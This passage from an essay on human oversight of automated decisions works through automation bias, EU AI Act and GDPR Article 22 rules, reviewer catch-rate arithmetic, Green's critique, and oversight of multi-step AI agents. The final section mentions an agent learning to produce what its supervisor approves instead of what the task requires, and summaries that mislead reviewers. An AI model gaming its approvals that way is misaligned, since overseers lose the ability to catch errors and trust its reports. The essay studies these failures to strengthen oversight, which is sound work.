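Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed that the article no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the Council has since agreed its negotiating position,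 but talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

### Whether awareness of the bias reduces it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats awareness of automation bias as a safeguard, but training people about the bias did not reliably prevent it in a cockpit simulator. If most recommendations are right, an overseer who becomes suspicious and rejects them at random will mostly reject right ones. Awareness helps only if it leads her to check evidence that distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones.

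Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty is also hard to enforce. They criticize the Act for concentrating on providers and so neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases an overseer gets per hour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing whether overseers notice errors requires giving them cases that contain errors.

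### How many errors get past a reviewer

In a hypothetical example, Farah works in a benefits office, where she reviews a program's recommendations to grant or refuse claims. She spends three minutes on each, so 1,000 recommendations take her 50 hours. The program is wrong 2% of the time, so 20 of the recommendations are wrong. She catches and corrects 30% of these errors, or 6, and misses the other 14. Her review therefore reduces the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 1.4%.

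This assumes that she never rejects a right recommendation. If she rejects 6 of the 980 right ones, about 0.6%, the office makes as many mistakes as it would without her. If letting an error through does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right recommendation, it takes 60 wrong rejections to cancel the benefit of her review. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors may therefore help or do harm, depending on how often she rejects right recommendations, which organizations seldom measure.

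Now suppose the office processes ten times as many claims. If it hires nine more reviewers like Farah, the catch rate stays the same, but ten times as many errors get through. If Farah has to review them all in the same 50 hours, she has 18 seconds per claim. Her catch rate will fall, though it is hard to say how far, so the table shows two possibilities.

| Situation | Errors | Catch rate | Caught | Let through |
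|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims, 3 minutes each | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| 10,000 claims, ten reviewers, 3 minutes each | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 10,000 claims, Farah alone, catch rate halves | 200 | 15% | 30 | 170 |
| 10,000 claims, Farah alone, catch rate falls in proportion to time | 200 | 3% | 6 | 194 |

In the last row, Farah catches the same six errors as before, but the number she misses rises from 14 to 194. She may catch even fewer, because 18 seconds might not be long enough to open the file. Her margin for false alarms also shrinks, since wrongly rejecting 6 of the 9,800 right recommendations, or 0.06%, now cancels out the benefit of the six errors she catches.

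A more accurate program could make up for the lost time. With a 3% catch rate, the office would again miss 14 errors if the program's error rate fell from 2% to about 0.14%. An organization that plans to expand an AI system without hiring more reviewers is in effect relying on such an improvement, although it will still record every case as reviewed by a person.

### Whether someone who rarely disagrees is deciding

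Even a perfect reviewer of Farah's program would accept 98% of its recommendations, so rare disagreement doesn't show that the machine is deciding. The bank's refusals in the SCHUFA case don't show this by themselves either, because a bank that examined every applicant's finances independently might also refuse most people with low scores.

Under some official guidance, regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This gives organizations a reason to aim for a certain number of overrides. If a reviewer had to reject 100 of 1,000 recommendations and only 20 were wrong, she would reject at least 80 correct ones.

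A better question is whether Farah would have answered differently if the file had been different. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a similar criterion for work that people delegate to AI: every consequential choice should come with a statement of what would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. Farah might write that she granted a claim because the applicant's income was below the limit. A colleague could then check the income, and whether Farah refused claims where it was above the limit. She can accept 98% of recommendations and still be deciding, provided she reliably rejects those that conflict with the file.

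### Green's case against oversight policies

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining the term.

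Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He cites research like that described above, as well as an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm as more accurate than people, yet answer critics by saying that a person has the final say. Austria's employment service, for instance, defended its algorithm as objective and precise, but also as only a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the person with the final say takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

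Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court said that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this contradictory, since a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them. The court's position may be more coherent than Green suggests, since it could allow a score to change some sentences and still find that it hadn't changed this one. But Green's practical point still holds, because judges can't easily tell how much a score has influenced them.

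Defenders of human review can point to the European Commission, which called oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks of AI when it proposed the AI Act. They can also point to a study, cited by Green himself, in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child-welfare algorithm's errors. Green compares reviewers with what the policies promise, but defenders can compare them with having no reviewer. Farah catches only 6 errors in 20, which is unreliable but better than catching none if she makes few false rejections.

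The right comparison depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, a weak reviewer may prevent some harm. If people accepted the algorithm because review was promised, the 14 errors that Farah misses are partly a result of the oversight policy. Green's evidence on this is mainly individual cases, which can't show how often a system would have been rejected without that promise. Front-line workers also don't always take the blame. In Reno, the officer has immunity and the city faces the lawsuit.

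People may also value human review for reasons other than accuracy. Green cites an argument by Binns that treating people as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context. A reviewer who hears an appeal can also learn things that were never in the file. Errors may also be more common among appealed cases than among all cases. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and half of the people affected by those errors appeal along with 5% of the other 980, then 10 of the 59 appeals concern errors. That is 17% of appeals, compared with 2% of all recommendations. Green replies that relying on appeals places the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal.

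He doesn't recommend leaving decisions to algorithms. Instead, an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. This process would take longer than adding an oversight clause, and laboratory evidence might not apply to the agency's own staff. But the process would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system and set the workload.

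### Other ways to use a reviewer's time

Farah could spend half an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen claims instead of three minutes on every claim. The sample would contain 2 errors on average, so if she catches 90% of the errors she encounters, she would catch about 1.8, down from 6. But the office could use her results to estimate how often the program is wrong. If she finds 2 errors in the 100 claims, the rate of errors that she can detect is probably between 0.2% and 7%. That is precise enough to reveal a program that is wrong 20% of the time, but not to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%.

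Reviewing the riskiest 100 claims catches more errors than a quick look at everything if those claims contain more than a third of the errors, because 90% of a third is 30%. But the office has to know where errors are likely, and it should keep some random checks in case it is wrong. Sampling also leaves 900 people with no reviewer. Decisions on their claims may then be solely automated under Article 22, and the office would need to rely on one of the article's exceptions.

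An office can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as researchers do. If Farah catches 15 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 18% and 45%. The office also needs to re-examine some of her rejections, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Planting errors takes extra work, staff may resent the tests, and someone has to remove each planted error before it affects a real person. Adding 50 errors to Farah's 1,000 claims also raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to almost 7%, which could make her more alert than usual and lead the office to overestimate her catch rate. The office will also overestimate it if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

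Having Farah answer before she sees the recommendation would reduce overreliance, though such designs have not reliably improved overall accuracy. It would also show which answers she changed because of the recommendation. But she would have to do the whole task herself, so the program would save little or no labor.

A human reviewer may gain more from evidence that doesn't come from the program, as the Royal Majesty's officers would have from checking Loran-C, a separate positioning system. For a benefits claim, this evidence might be a payslip or a call to the applicant. Lumbroso cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check helped them tell the two apart. But independent evidence costs money to collect, and for some predictions, such as whether a patient will become violent, the evidence available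 today may not be enough to tell.

Another option is to add a second reviewer, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches. Two people who each catch 30% of errors catch 51% between them if their misses are unrelated (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. She may also look less carefully if she knows that a colleague has approved the case, so the Act's requirement that the two verify it separately matters as much as the number of reviewers.

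If tests show that a reviewer catches almost nothing, it may be best to remove her. The office saves 50 hours and can no longer point to her as a safeguard, which makes it clear that whoever chose the program is responsible for its errors. But even a poor reviewer might notice an obvious failure, such as the program refusing every claim on the same day, so the office would need an automatic alarm or a random check to replace her. The office may also lose its legal basis for the decision if no exception to Article 22 applies. A law intended to keep people involved can therefore encourage an office to keep a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

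### When overrides should be harder

Where overrides make outcomes worse, as they did for most of the bail judges, organizations have reason to encourage people to defer to the machine more often. They could require a written reason or a supervisor's approval before an override. Green mentions that some agencies already do this and calls for research on whether it helps.

A rule that makes rejecting advice more work may lead people to reject both wrong and right advice less often, as workers in Beck and colleagues' study did when they had to type corrections. The rule therefore makes sense where an organization has measured its overrides and found that most of them do harm. Elsewhere it could turn underreliance into overreliance.

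Requiring a written reason for each override would at least make overrides easier to examine. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in ways that differed by race. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so researchers found the pattern only later, by analyzing many cases together. A court could also ask each judge to name a fact that the algorithm lacks. That would still allow the overrides that seem to help, since the better judges in the bail study tended to use such facts.

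Deference also makes sense only if the machine is designed for the right goal. A bail algorithm that predicts missed hearings doesn't measure how jail affects a defendant's children, and a judge who considers them isn't making a mistake. Green argues that if an algorithm leaves out something essential to a decision, officials should change it or stop using it instead of relying on overrides. That is sound advice for considerations that arise in most cases, but designers can't include every fact that matters only rarely, so some room for overrides is still worthwhile.

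### When the machine is better than the reviewer

Organizations often adopt a machine because it is more accurate than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green calls this an impossible task, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge also warned that people's skills deteriorate once a machine does most of the work, so staff may become even less able to correct it over time.

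A weaker judge can help a stronger one, but not by overruling it. Suppose Farah, working alone, judges 90% of claims correctly, the program judges 98% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claims, they will disagree on 116, with the program wrong on 18 and Farah wrong on 98. On 2 other claims, both will be wrong and so agree.

If the office follows Farah whenever Farah and the program disagree, it makes 100 errors. If it follows the program, it makes 20. But 18 of those 20 errors are among the 116 disagreements, so the disagreements are a good place to look for more evidence. If further investigation always finds the right answer, only 2 errors remain. To improve on following the program, the investigation has to be right in more than about 84% of the disagreements, because the program is already right that often.

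Investigating disagreements between Farah and the program works less well as the program improves. If the program is right 99.9% of the time, it will be at fault in fewer than 1% of the disagreements, so investigating them will mostly uncover Farah's own mistakes. Auditing the program by sampling also takes more work. Lijo calculated that it would take 352 audited drafts without an error to be confident that the error rate is below about 0.85%. Being equally confident that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

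People can still oversee a superior machine when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Almost nobody can find the two prime factors of a large number by hand, but anyone with a calculator can multiply two proposed factors to check them. Lumbroso describes a harder case, in which he had AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language he didn't need to read. He tested each function he had asked for, and the systems provided screenshots and explanations for each design choice. He could verify that the application did what he wanted, but by his own account he could only read and question the technical explanations. He could have missed a security flaw that didn't affect how the screens worked.

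### When an AI system acts in many steps

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of a mistake, and the mistakes are unrelated, about 39% of tasks will contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A supervisor who approves every step and catches 30% of the mistakes reduces that share to about 30% (1 − 0.993⁵⁰), but has to make 50 decisions per task.

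Inspecting only the finished work would do better than checking every step if it caught more than a quarter of the tasks that went wrong. That seems achievable when people can test the result, such as a program or a set of accounts. A supervisor who approves only the steps that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, has time to look at each one.

People can approve a step without understanding it. Lumbroso observes that several coding agents ask people to allow or deny commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. Some systems now have a second AI model vet these requests, or show the person a summary of the agent's reasons for proceeding. Lumbroso warns that an agent that needs only approval will learn what its supervisor accepts instead of what the task requires. When agents supervise other agents, each works from a guess about what the next will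 approve, and errors in these guesses can build up unnoticed.

Extra layers of review add less protection when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Three reviewers who each miss 70% of errors would together miss only 34% if their misses were unrelated, but they would still miss 70% if a well-written summary misled all three in the same way.

As a remedy, Lumbroso proposes that agents attach reasons that someone can check. For example, an agent that kept the newer of two conflicting versions of a file might explain that the older one relied on a component that no longer exists. A reviewer can open the file and check this. He also recommends that every report list what the agent did not verify. A second reader would test these reports by trying to predict from them what the agent would do if the circumstances changed.

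The evidence for this is thin. Lumbroso presents three episodes from his own work as illustrations and acknowledges that a skilled person using a capable model might have done just as well without these methods. Written reasons can also persuade people without improving their decisions, as in Lane and colleagues' experiment. A checkable reason protects against errors only if somebody checks it. A supervisor has time to check only a few steps out of hundreds, so an organization would do well to decide in advance which ones matter most instead of leaving the choice to whoever is on duty.
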